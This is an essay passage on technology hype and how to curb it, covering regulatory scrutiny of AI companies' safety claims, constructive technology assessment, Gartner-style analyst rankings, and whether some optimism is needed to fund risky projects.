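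On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, the same day the company was pitching its shares to investors. Anthropic had warned investors that it would probably face disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi wrote in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) that the demand appeared to confirm the warning. It may have, but OpenAI had received the same kind of subpoena, and the FTC said that people at other AI companies had to testify too.

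At that stage the FTC was still gathering evidence and had not accused either company of breaking the law. PYMNTS's *SEC’s AI Disclosure Scrutiny Meets Growing Unease Over Infrastructure Financing* (2026) reported in November that the SEC was examining what AI companies disclose.

If the FTC held AI companies to the Workado standard, they would need evidence for their safety claims before making them. But their lawyers might then replace specific claims with vague ones, because "our model refused 98 per cent of dangerous requests in this test" is much easier to challenge in court than "we take safety seriously". A law against false claims therefore works better alongside a duty to publish test results, because companies cannot then avoid scrutiny by saying less.

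### Asking people before the design is fixed

In 1980 David Collingridge described a dilemma about controlling technology: early on, people can still change a technology but do not know what it will do, and by the time they know, it is hard to change. Dutch researchers developed *constructive technology assessment* in the 1980s to influence technologies early. Organisers bring developers together with future users, regulators and critics, and have them work through several scenarios.

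For example, the maker of an AI system that writes up medical appointments might learn from nurses that checking its notes takes longer than writing their own. The maker could then change the design, or promise less, before a hospital signs a contract. Enactors and funders usually write the requirements in the promise-requirement cycle, but this method gives a say to the people the result will affect.

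Alvial-Palavicino (2015), in *The Future as Practice*, similarly contrasts innovation driven by big promises with "collective experimentation", in which users help try out a technology. She treats these as ideal types and thinks expectations will matter in both.

There is little evidence that early deliberation makes expectations more accurate. The closest recent study, *On different lanes* by Stein, Fraske and Schippl, used interviews and strategy documents to examine trials of driverless vehicles in Hamburg and Karlsruhe. They argue that trial results mainly change people's expectations about what is feasible, and affect a city's broader vision only indirectly and slowly. But the study did not test constructive technology assessment. David Guston evaluated the first American citizens' panel of this general kind, held in 1997, and found that it had very little effect on policy.

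A proper test would compare similar projects with and without early deliberation to see which produced better forecasts or fewer unpleasant surprises. Companies could still misuse the method by inviting friendly participants or by asking for advice after settling the design.

Even a workshop run in good faith can spread hype. In 2007 the philosopher Alfred Nordmann complained that people who debate the ethics of a speculative technology start to treat it as if it were coming. If parents spend a weekend discussing how children should live with superintelligent tutors, they may go home convinced that such tutors are coming. The organisers should therefore include a scenario in which the technology disappoints.

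### The business of judging promises

Companies can already pay someone to judge promises about technology. *Managed Channels in the Wild Sea of Hype*, a chapter from a book on hype in the digital economy, argues that analysts and consultants have made a business of managing expectations since the dotcom crash. Firms like Gartner question software companies in private briefings, rank them and sell the rankings to customers. The chapter calls the result "tamed hype", as opposed to the "wild" hype that entrepreneurs spread without anyone checking it.

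This can impose some discipline. A start-up that expects an analyst to ask for justification may drop its wildest claims before the meeting, and a customer can compare several products in the same terms. But software companies have responded by hiring specialists who coach them to fit the analysts' frameworks. A coached company may have a better product or may only have learned what analysts like to hear.

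Gartner's message has also changed. Jackie Fenn recalled that the hype cycle began as "an adopter beware type of message". Gartner later encouraged clients to treat hype as an opportunity and sorted them into aggressive, moderate and conservative types by how early they were willing to buy. This advice helps a company decide when to act on a promise, but the company still has to find out whether the promise is true.

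The chapter acknowledges that the analysts cannot verify claims about the future either, but argues that they can make informed judgements about which are more likely to come true. They have an awkward incentive, because Gartner earns money from both the companies it rates and those companies' customers. They also face little legal risk if they are wrong. In 2020 Connecticut's highest court rejected a defamation claim by the software company NetScout over a Gartner ranking, because the court considered the ranking an opinion.

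So the business probably constrains how companies present their promises more than what they promise. The chapter leaves open how much the business has changed customers' decisions. Gartner could provide better evidence by counting how many of the start-ups it named "Cool Vendors" ten years ago delivered what they had promised, and comparing the result with similar start-ups it had passed over.

### Is some hype necessary?

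The main objection to all these remedies is that people might never start difficult projects if they knew the odds. The economist Albert Hirschman made a version of this argument in 1967. He thought people often underestimate both a project's difficulties and their own ability to solve them, so ignorance leads them into work that turns out well.

Bent Flyvbjerg tested Hirschman's idea in 2016 on about 2,000 construction and infrastructure projects. If Hirschman was right, unexpected benefits should usually have outweighed unexpected costs, but this happened in only about one project in five. Other researchers dispute the test, and such projects are not much like new technologies. The test also leaves out gains to people outside a project, such as those who used the fibre-optic cables that remained after the dotcom crash.

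Hype also causes harm. In interviews about healthcare AI by De Togni and colleagues, a senior data scientist said that it had led to a "tremendous amount of poorly designed systems", some with racial and gender biases.

An honest forecast that a project will probably fail need not put investors off. Suppose a fusion project costs £20 million and has a 5 per cent chance of returning £1 billion. Its expected return is £50 million, so an investor who can afford to lose the money has good reason to back it. If she backs 20 such projects whose outcomes are independent, she spends £400 million for an expected return of £1 billion, and has about a 36 per cent chance of losing the full £400 million.

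If the director instead claims a 50 per cent chance, the investor may pay far more than the project is worth, perhaps with money that would otherwise have gone to a better project. Exaggeration can raise total investment, but it makes good projects harder to find.

This reply works best for large investors and governments, who can spread their bets. A small investor may sensibly refuse a 5 per cent chance, and a director who is the only honest applicant may lose the money to a bolder rival. The second problem is a reason to apply rules such as registration to every applicant at once. Some projects would still go unfunded because most of their benefits would go to the public rather than to investors. A government that wants those benefits can pay for the work openly, so nobody has to mislead investors into funding it.
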